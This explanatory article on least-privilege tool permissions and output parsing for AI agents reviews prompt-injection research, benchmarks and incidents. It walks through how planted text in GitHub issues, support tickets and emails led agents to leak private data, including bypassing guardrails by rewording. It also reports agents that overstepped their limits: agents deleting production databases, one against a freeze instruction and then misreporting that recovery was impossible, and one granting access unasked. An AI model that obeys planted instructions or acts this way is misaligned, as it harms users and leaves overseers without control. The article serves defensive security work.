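# Least-privilege tool permissions for AI agents: choosing the tools and parsing their output

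## How agents use tools, and how tool output can steer them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, holds that a program should have only the authority its task needs. An agent should therefore have few tools, each with narrow permissions. Parsing is a companion measure in which ordinary code extracts the fields the task needs from a tool's output and discards the rest before the model reads any of it. Both measures matter because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email in the same form, as text, and may act on either.

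### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. On each turn, the program around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model then produces text, which may include a proposed call made up of a tool's name and its arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the program uses whatever credential it holds to run the tool, then adds the output to the context. On the next turn, the model reads this longer context and either proposes another call or writes its answer to the user.

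Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a server offers tools and a client, on the agent's side, uses them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the July 2026 specification, defines the sequence. The client requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a unique name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call, the server returns a result and the client passes it to the model. A result may be free text or structured data with named fields. A server can declare those fields in advance, which makes parsing much easier, but the standard doesn't require it to.

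### An assistant and an invoice

Suppose an office assistant has twelve tools, and a user asks it to find the due date of a printing firm's invoice and put it in the calendar.

| Tool | What it does | Reads or writes | Needed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_email | Finds messages by keyword | Reads | Yes |
| read_email | Returns one message in full | Reads | Yes |
| send_email | Sends a message to any address | Writes | No |
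| delete_email | Deletes a message | Writes | No |
| search_events | Finds calendar entries | Reads | No |
| create_event | Adds an entry, with optional participants | Writes | Yes |
| delete_event | Removes an entry | Writes | No |
| search_files | Finds stored files | Reads | No |
| read_file | Returns a file's contents | Reads | No |
| share_file | Gives another person access to a file | Writes | No |
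| search_web | Returns search results | Reads | No |
| fetch_page | Returns the text of a web page | Reads | No |

The task takes three turns of tool use. The model first proposes a search for the word "invoice", and the program returns the senders, subjects and opening lines of six messages. The model then requests the printing firm's message and receives all of it, including the greeting, bank details and footer. Finally, it proposes a calendar entry for the date it found. The task needs only that date, but the rest of the message and the opening lines of five unrelated ones also enter the context as raw tool output and stay there for the remaining turns.

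Real inventories look much like this one, with more tools that change things than tools that only read. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, has eleven mail tools, of which seven write and four read. The high-risk tools are those that change lasting state outside the agent, such as by sending, paying or deleting. The invoice task needs at least one of them, because adding a calendar entry is a write. The calendar function that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists for its test agents has the same optional field for participants, and on many calendar services naming a participant sends that person an invitation. So even the three-tool version of the assistant can send text to an outside address.

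The "needed" column is also based on a guess that the due date is in the body of the email. If the firm sent it as an attachment, the assistant would need read_file too, and nobody can know that until the assistant opens the message. Christodorescu and colleagues see this as a general problem. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs when the user installs it, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. In their example, a request to comment on one numbered issue in a software project requires write access to a single comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write access.

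### Why tool output can act as an instruction

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of the problem and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. Most earlier work on subverting language models assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves web pages or emails, an attacker can plant instructions in them for the model to read. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also foresaw attacks on email assistants, since an assistant that both reads and sends mail could forward planted instructions to other mailboxes.

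Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database never interprets the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with less authority than the model can get it to use its authority for them.

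*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) examined nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Better prompts and further training did not produce a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the architecture by rotating the numerical representation of data, so that it reaches the model in a different form from instructions. This improved separation scores but does not guarantee that a model will always keep the two separate.

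Developers mark which text in the context came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models' internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of each role and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity alone. When they applied it to text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output, the classifier estimated a 79 to 88% probability of user text in three of the models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

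That is fairly direct evidence that style can outweigh the label, though only for models whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. In the same work, Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injection in a web page, and it succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. A less familiar kind of attack on the same task succeeded in 56 to 70%. They interpret this to mean that models have learned to recognise known attacks, which does little to protect them against new ones.

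Training models to ignore every instruction in tool output would not work, because agents need some of those instructions, as Christodorescu and colleagues argue. Tool documentation comes from outside, and it has to change what the agent does, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. In the invoice case, the printing firm might write that a corrected invoice replaces this one, and a good assistant would look for it. Such a message differs from an attack in who wrote it and how much it changes the task, but a model has no dependable way to tell who wrote it.

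An attacker needs only the user's email address to send them a message containing instructions to forward private mail. If the assistant's search returns that message and the model treats the instructions as the user's, the model proposes a call to send_email. The call is well-formed and comes from the same model as every other call, so the program runs it.

### What "the agent can send email" may mean

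David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. How bad that would be depends on four facts about each tool, which are easy to confuse.

An agent's inventory is all the tools connected to it. The assistant's inventory includes send_email, whatever the user asks for.

The exposed tool set is the part of the inventory that the model can call at a given step. For the invoice task, a client could cut it to three tools. An MCP server can also shorten its list by offering only the tools that the caller's scopes permit (a scope is a named bundle of permissions that a service grants to an application). However, the server cannot tailor its list to one conversation, because the July revision removed sessions and a server's list no longer varies between connections, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The client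 must therefore narrow the list to fit a task, either by dropping tools itself or by presenting a narrower credential.

The program can refuse a call to a tool it has shown the model. For example, it can require the user's consent before running send_email, or reject any address outside the user's contacts. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. A model can also produce the name of a tool whose description it has never read. If the program runs any call with a valid name, hiding the description doesn't prevent the model from using the tool.

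The last element is the permission, which is what the credential behind the tool allows, whatever the tool's description says. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) separates permission from tools by modelling an agent as a model, a tool set, an execution environment and the authority available to the agent. Authority often comes with the environment, even though nobody granted it for the task. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent built on GPT-5.1 with five general tools went beyond its task in all ten baseline runs, through secrets stored in its environment. Ten runs of a purpose-built scenario don't establish how often this happens with deployed agents, but they show that an agent can reach more than its list of tools suggests.

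Commercial connectors have the same gap. The documentation of Scalekit, a connector vendor, gives a sample set-up for Google accounts with read-only access to mail but much wider access to the calendar and stored files. It also describes a service account that can act as any user in the workspace, so an assistant that handles one person's invoices might run on a credential that opens every colleague's mailbox. Removing send_email from the tool list of the assistant above does not change its mail credential. If that credential were read-only, the mail service would reject an outgoing message even if the model proposed it and the program let it through.

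### AgentDojo and its three measures

Most experiments on these defences use one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces with working tools and invented data. Each workplace has user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have, such as moving money to the attacker's account. Each pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same workplace is a security test case.

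| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo places the planted text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. Tool descriptions go into the prompt, tool output comes back as text, and some tasks need as many as 18 tool calls. Ordinary code inspects the simulated workplace afterwards to check, for example, whether a bill was paid and whether the attacker received money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. The benchmark has since grown. *agentdojo inspect*, a version in the US government's data catalogue, added workspace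 tasks involving mass data theft, which the original has adopted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs of user tasks and attacks.

It comes with three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effect. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

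For example, an agent might be tested on a small suite with 10 user tasks and 4 injection tasks, which makes 40 pairs. Without an attack, it completes 8 of the 10 user tasks, so its benign utility is 80%. Under attack, it does what the attacker wanted in 10 of the 40 pairs, an attack success rate of 25%. In 24 pairs it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, so its utility under attack is 60%. In the other 6 pairs it does neither, perhaps because the planted text disrupted its work.

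An attack success rate means little without the other two figures. An agent that refuses every request has a rate of 0%, and a weak model can have a low rate because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and gave this as a likely reason. The rate also depends heavily on how much of the tool output an attacker controls. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack suite, where the attacker wrote a large part of what the tools returned.

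Researchers also count successful attacks differently. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tries seven attack templates on each of 130 pairs and counts the attack on a pair as successful if any template works. An agent that resists most attempts can still have a high attack success rate under that rule, so the rate is not comparable with one from a test that made a single attempt per pair.

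## The argument for least privilege, and what it leaves unprotected

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege among eight design principles. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate using "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An accident or error then does less damage. Privileged programs also have fewer ways to interact, which makes improper use of privilege less likely, and anyone who investigates a misuse has fewer programs to audit.

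Saltzer and Schroeder proposed least privilege to limit the damage a flaw can do, not to eliminate flaws. Users had gained unauthorised access in penetration tests of many different systems, and nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws. The same reasoning applies to agents, because nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from following planted instructions.

Their list also includes fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. People soon notice a mistake in such a rule because it usually locks out somebody who should have access, but they may not notice a mistake in a list of prohibitions, which lets somebody in. Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Both principles also appear in current advice on agents.

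### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

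Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence it held. The compiler could not specify which it was using for a given write. Applying least privilege would mean narrowing the licence to the statistics file, which would have saved the billing records. But Hardy notes that the statistics file needs protection too. A user could have named that file instead, and the compiler has to be able to write to it.

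His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own capability only to write statistics. A user without a capability for the billing file could not send output to it.

This works because the compiler's programmer knows which line of code writes statistics and which writes debugging output. An agent has no such lines, and the program that runs its calls cannot tell whether the user or a stranger's email prompted a given call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, adds that authority in an agent system may pass through the user, the company running the agent, the agent itself and any sub-agents it starts.

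### Why the task is hard to pin down

To apply least privilege, somebody has to know what the job is. Tymshare's staff knew what a compiler did before they installed it, but an agent's job changes with each request, as Christodorescu and colleagues observed. The request is also a poor specification. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "triage these tickets", which states a goal but doesn't list the permitted operations, objects and recipients. Ordinary OAuth scopes can't supply this detail. A scope that allows an application to read files doesn't specify which files or for what purpose, and the credential may remain valid after the task is over.

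A developer can grant broad access at the start, which defeats the purpose of least privilege, or grant narrow access as each call comes up, which requires a way to judge whether the task justifies the call. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that derives limits on access from the wording of the request. They warn that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could produce limits that are too wide.

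The timing of the limits also matters. If the system sets them before the model reads any tool output, a stranger's email cannot influence them. But if the invoice's due date turns out to be in an attachment, either the assistant fails or something has to widen its access after untrusted text has entered the context.

### Five levels at which to cut privilege

Surapani and colleagues define least privilege at five levels. The table applies them to the assistant that must find a due date and put it in the calendar.

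| Level | What it restricts | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the model can see | Three of the twelve: search_email, read_email and create_event |
| Invocation | Whether the current step requires the tool | create_event only once the assistant has a due date |
| Argument | The object, recipient, path or amount in a call | One entry in the user's own calendar, with no participants |
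| Data | How much of a tool's output reaches the model | The due date, without the rest of the message or the five unrelated ones |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that looks for the invoice can read mail but cannot write to the calendar |

Giving the assistant fewer tools is the simplest of these, but Surapani and colleagues consider it weak by itself because each remaining tool can still do everything it could before. The assistant could still send invitations through create_event, and only a rule about the tool's arguments would prevent that.

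*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) formalises control at each step. The state s_t is the set of facts established by step t. Each tool i that can cause harm has a set of authorisation facts, α_i, and the model may see the tool only if all of them are in the state (α_i ⊆ s_t). Running a tool adds its results to the state. For example, create_event might require that the user has asked for a calendar entry and that the assistant has a due date. The tool stays hidden until read_email supplies the date. This prevents the assistant from writing to the calendar too early, but the tool appears just after the model has read a stranger's message, when instructions planted in that message could lead the model to misuse it.

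At the data level, least privilege limits tool output for the same reason it limits tools. An assistant that needs one date doesn't need the firm's bank details, just as it doesn't need send_email. Surapani and colleagues include this level chiefly to protect sensitive fields. Indirect prompt injection is a second reason to limit output, since the search alone puts text from up to six senders in front of the model. If ordinary code extracts the date and discards the rest, none of those senders can pass the model a sentence, though one could still supply a false date.

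Limits can get lost when one agent hands work to another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

### Do fewer tools always mean less risk?

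Removing tools rests on an assumption, which comes from AgenTRIM, a system that filters an agent's tools at each step. Let R(T) be the risk of running an agent with the tool set T. Then:

if T1 ⊆ T2, then R(T1) ≤ R(T2).

In words, taking tools away never increases the risk. Whether that is true depends on what R measures.

R(T) is the worst harm that an attacker in full control of the model could do with the set of tools T. If T2 contains every tool in T1, then any sequence of calls possible with T1 is also possible with T2, so R(T1) ≤ R(T2). This holds provided that the permissions behind the tools in T1 are the same in both cases.

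Now suppose R(T) is the expected harm in ordinary use, which also depends on which tools the model chooses. Take an agent with one tool that returns a single message and another that exports a whole mailbox of 10,000. If it uses the narrow tool in 95% of tasks and the broad one in 5%, it reads an average of about 501 messages per task. If a developer removes the narrow tool and the agent exports the mailbox every time, the average rises to 10,000. The worst case hasn't changed, but the expected exposure is about twenty times higher. These figures are invented, but they show that the assumption can fail.

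Models' behavior makes this plausible. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), the tool-choice benchmark ToolPrivBench showed that models often pick a more powerful tool than they need, and do so more often after a temporary failure. This support is only indirect, since a failing tool differs from a missing one. People can react to restrictions in a similar way. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many approval requests lead users to grant broad permission once and have the system remember it.

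The order in which a developer removes tools matters. Removing the mailbox export while keeping the single-message tool lowers both the worst case and the expected exposure, but neither falls if the developer removes the single-message tool first.

### Combinations of permissions

Reviewing tools one at a time can miss a danger that arises only when an agent has several. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together allow an attacker to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out through the external channel. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already used the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it.

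The number of tools is a poor guide to whether an agent has all three features. Willison points to one GitHub connector that could read issues written by strangers, read private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them. The outward channel can also be hard to spot, because data can leave in a request to load an image or in a link that the user clicks. The invoice assistant still has all three features after a developer cuts its tools from twelve to three. Its mail tools return private messages and strangers' text, and its calendar tool can send invitations.

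Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not run autonomously. At a minimum, it requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta applies this to an assistant that reads and answers email. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has approved the draft.

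The two rules differ on the invoice task. Blocking the participants field stops the agent from sending data out through the calendar, which is the risk Willison's rule addresses. But Meta's third property includes any change of state, even a private calendar entry, so a strict reading of Meta's rule would require the user to approve the entry. A developer could instead split the work, with one session reading the mail and a fresh one writing to the calendar. That helps only if the first session passes on just a date, because a paragraph of text can contain the planted instructions.

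Meta's original diagram of its rule labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. Willison objected in his post *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) that this pair can do harm even without private data. An agent that reads bug reports from the public and can edit a company's website has no secrets to leak, but a planted instruction could still make it deface the site. Meta presents the rule as protection against the most serious consequences of prompt injection and calls it a supplement to least privilege. It also lists excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve. For example, an agent that never reads outside text would satisfy the rule even if it could delete every file in the company.

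Read access alone can also reveal more than one would expect from any single permission. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, email and contacts, and so infers relationships that don't appear in any one of those sources.

### Permissions spread across several agents

Splitting permissions between agents may only move the problem. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that a review should cover what an agent can do through other agents as well as directly. For example, an agent that cannot open a sensitive file may be able to approve another agent's access to it.

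Parisel draws an organisation's resources as a tree, with departments as branches. The distance between two different resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is the whole organisation, D is 0 and the distance is 0.5. If it is a department one level down, D is 1 and the distance is 0.125. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources.

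Suppose a mail assistant can write to a shared office folder, and a payments agent can read that folder and the suppliers' bank records. Neither agent can both read the mail and pay. In Parisel's model, the mail assistant can still influence the payments agent, because it writes where the payments agent reads. The strength of that influence is the greatest distance between anything the mail assistant can write and anything the payments agent can read. If the bank records are in a different department from the folder and have a multiplier of 1.75, the strength is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875. If they are in the same department, it is about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags only the cross-department arrangement, and it then counts the payments agent's actions as part of the mail assistant's effective reach.

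The theory helps find configurations that deserve a closer look. Parisel states that a high score is not evidence that data has flowed or that one agent can command another, and the threshold is a policy choice. The theory does cover a case that delegation rules miss, because these two agents share a folder but never hand each other a task.

### What official and industry guidance recommends

Current guidance largely applies the 1975 principles to tool calls. *Secure agent tool usage*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide, recommends checking every call against a written policy before it runs, and validating both the arguments and the tool's response. It also recommends human approval for high-risk operations, and rate limits to contain the damage from an agent caught in a loop. The guide ranks organisations on five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, agents have blanket access and the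 model's reasoning is the only control. At the fourth, a gateway outside the model refuses any call that no rule permits. The guide also warns against checking what users type while trusting the arguments the model generates.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports similar advice from staff at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They call refusing tool calls by default the most critical pattern for securing agents. They also want access restricted at the data level, with the retrieval system applying the user's own permissions and filtering the results before they reach the model. And they advise against giving one component all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

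OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software risks, places prompt injection first among threats to AI applications, according to Help Net Security. Its guidance also covers tool misuse and excessive agency, where an agent has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there, a distinction that underlies much of this advice.

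This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The SANS guidance has AWS authors, so it is not independent of AWS's own guidance, and AWS's higher maturity levels call for AWS products. The recommendations also draw on the same earlier work, Saltzer and Schroeder's principles and Willison's trifecta. None of this makes the advice wrong, but recommending a control doesn't show how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate tasks it blocks. Goel, who also recommends least privilege, rates policy checks medium to high for security but calls the ratings qualitative and dependent on context. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least-privilege systems. They want tests to report wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

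### When the needed tools are enough for the attack

An assistant that has only the tools its task requires can still be tricked into misusing them. Suppose the user next asks it to pay the printing firm's invoice, which requires a payment tool as well as access to the mail. An attacker sends a convincing invoice in the firm's name with a different account number, and the assistant pays it. This is parameter hijacking, in which an otherwise permitted call uses a false value that an attacker has planted. Least privilege doesn't prevent it here because the assistant needed both tools to do what the user asked.

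Hardy's statistics file was exposed for the same reason. The compiler needed permission to write there, and a user could make it write the wrong content. In some AgentDojo test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's, so a filter that keeps every needed tool cannot block the attack.

Parsing alone would not stop a payment to the attacker, because the task needs the account number and the extraction code would pass the attacker's number to the model in the correct format. A check on the argument could stop the payment if the company already had the firm's account number in a record that incoming mail could not change. A new supplier would have no such record, so someone would have to confirm the number another way, such as by telephoning the firm.

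## Incidents and demonstrations

Since 2025, researchers, vendors and customers have published detailed accounts of agents doing harm with tools they already had. Some describe real attacks, in which an outsider broke into someone else's system or account. Others describe demonstrations, in which researchers staged an attack to show that it worked. The rest describe accidents, in which the agent did the damage during an ordinary task.

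### Leaks that researchers staged

Two demonstrations on GitHub, about a year apart, used almost the same method. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the earlier demonstration. Its researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's MCP server and asked it to look at the open issues in a public repository. The server uses the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so the agent could also read the user's private repositories. One issue contained planted instructions, and after reading it, the agent fetched private data and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The leak included the names of private projects,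 the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. The company found no fault in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. It advised limiting the agent to the repositories it needs and published a rule that rejects any call to a second repository in the same session. The rule would have blocked this leak, but it would also block a legitimate task that spans two repositories. The rule runs on Invariant Labs' own security product, so the company had a commercial interest in recommending it.

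In July 2026 the security firm Noma reported a similar leak, which it named GitLost, from GitHub's Agentic Workflows. These run an agent automatically in response to events in a repository. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Noma's workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied using a comment tool. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers opened an issue disguised as a request from a sales executive, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers bypassed them with a small change of wording.

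Noma recommended giving such agents only the permissions they need and limiting what they can post in public. It also proposed that GitHub's documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the warning when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported the case. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the configuration. This is partly fair, because an agent that answers issues in one public repository seldom needs to read a private one.

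In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis staged an attack through the MCP server of Supabase, a company that provides databases to app developers. A developer asked the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor worked under a database role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that limit which records each user can see (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). An attacker had put instructions in one of the tickets. Cursor followed these instructions, read private records and copied them into a field that the attacker could see.

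Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that nobody has reported a customer losing data this way. The company denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, but accepts that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. Supabase offers a read-only mode, a mode that confines the agent to one project, and a setting that limits the model's tools. It had also wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is to keep agents away from production data, the live data that a business runs on.

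Read-only mode would have blocked the write that leaked the records. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, because the model can expose private data in its answers.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is harder to blame on an unnecessary permission, because this office assistant answers questions by retrieving material from the user's mail, files and chats. The research team Aim Labs found that one email with planted instructions could make Copilot send out other data from its context without the victim clicking anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack evaded both a classifier meant to catch injections and a filter on links.

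Reddy and Gujral call the Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit "real-world" because it worked on a product in use. It was still a demonstration, since The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use. Customers did not have to do anything to get the fix.

Copilot is meant to search a user's mail and files, so restricting its read access would have made it less useful. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, groups the attack with earlier ones in which a model put private data into the address of a web link. Copilot could more easily do without this outward channel, since an answer about someone's own mail seldom needs a link to a stranger's server.

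### Real attacks

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added an agent to their public repository to analyse each new issue and write a first response. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that the agent could read, write, edit and search files, fetch and search web pages, and run shell commands, which let it execute any program. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), adds that the agent had narrow GitHub permissions, which let it read the code and write to issues but not change the code.

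An attacker could do more than those permissions suggested, because the shell could run the attacker's program. The agent also shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated process that published Cline's nightly test versions. That process held the publishing credentials, and a program running in the agent's environment could plant files in the cache for it to load. The credentials were also too broad. Khan found that those for nightly versions could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

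Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, got no substantive answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February someone used the token that remained active to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan reports that Cline's program was otherwise unchanged and that OpenClaw is not malicious.

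The account that LWN relays also states as fact that the thief got the token by planting instructions in an issue title, which is likely but unproven. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows one user account opening and closing a series of test issues on 31 January. Khan calls the agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

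Khan advised Cline to remove the agent's shell and its tools for writing and editing files. Cline has since abandoned the agent and long-lived npm tokens, and says any future automation will be read-only, with no shell. Microsoft (2026) observed similar attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. One attacker hid instructions in a part of an issue that a browser does not display but the model receives.

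In a second real attack, in late May 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account and then reset the password. The attack required no planted text. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official briefly displayed pro-Iranian messages. Instagram says it has fixed the problem, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

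An assistant that helps people recover accounts may well need to change an email address, but only for someone who has shown that the account is theirs. The attack is a plain example of Hardy's confused deputy, since the assistant had authority over the accounts and the hackers did not.

### Accidents without an attacker

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

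That token was created for adding and removing web domains, according to a summary on bubbles.town. Railway still accepted it for deleting storage and did not ask for confirmation. The backups were in the same volume as the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Most of the published detail comes from Crane, who blames both suppliers.

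An earlier deletion happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his production database despite his explicit instruction to freeze changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was only a text instruction to the model and did not change the agent's access to the database.

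Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its system for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Of these changes, separating the databases does the most to apply least privilege, because it works even when the model ignores an instruction.

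An agent may also use a permission just because it has it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala recalls testing a company assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Nobody asked the assistant to grant access, but it skipped the request and called the permission service directly. This is one practitioner's account, and Vuppala does not say whether the call succeeded.

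His remedy is to give the assistant a connection that can check access but not change it. A separate service would hold the credential for changing access and use it only after the right person approved the request. Before release, he would repeat the urgent request to the assistant and confirm that the application refused it and the user's access had not changed.

In the last of these accidents, the agent read more than it needed. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* relays a report from NordLayer, a security vendor, about an engineer who asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to some software. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a settings file that also held production passwords and credentials for the personnel system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file, and its contents went to an outside AI service.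 When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share), which exposed more passwords.

### What would have stopped each case

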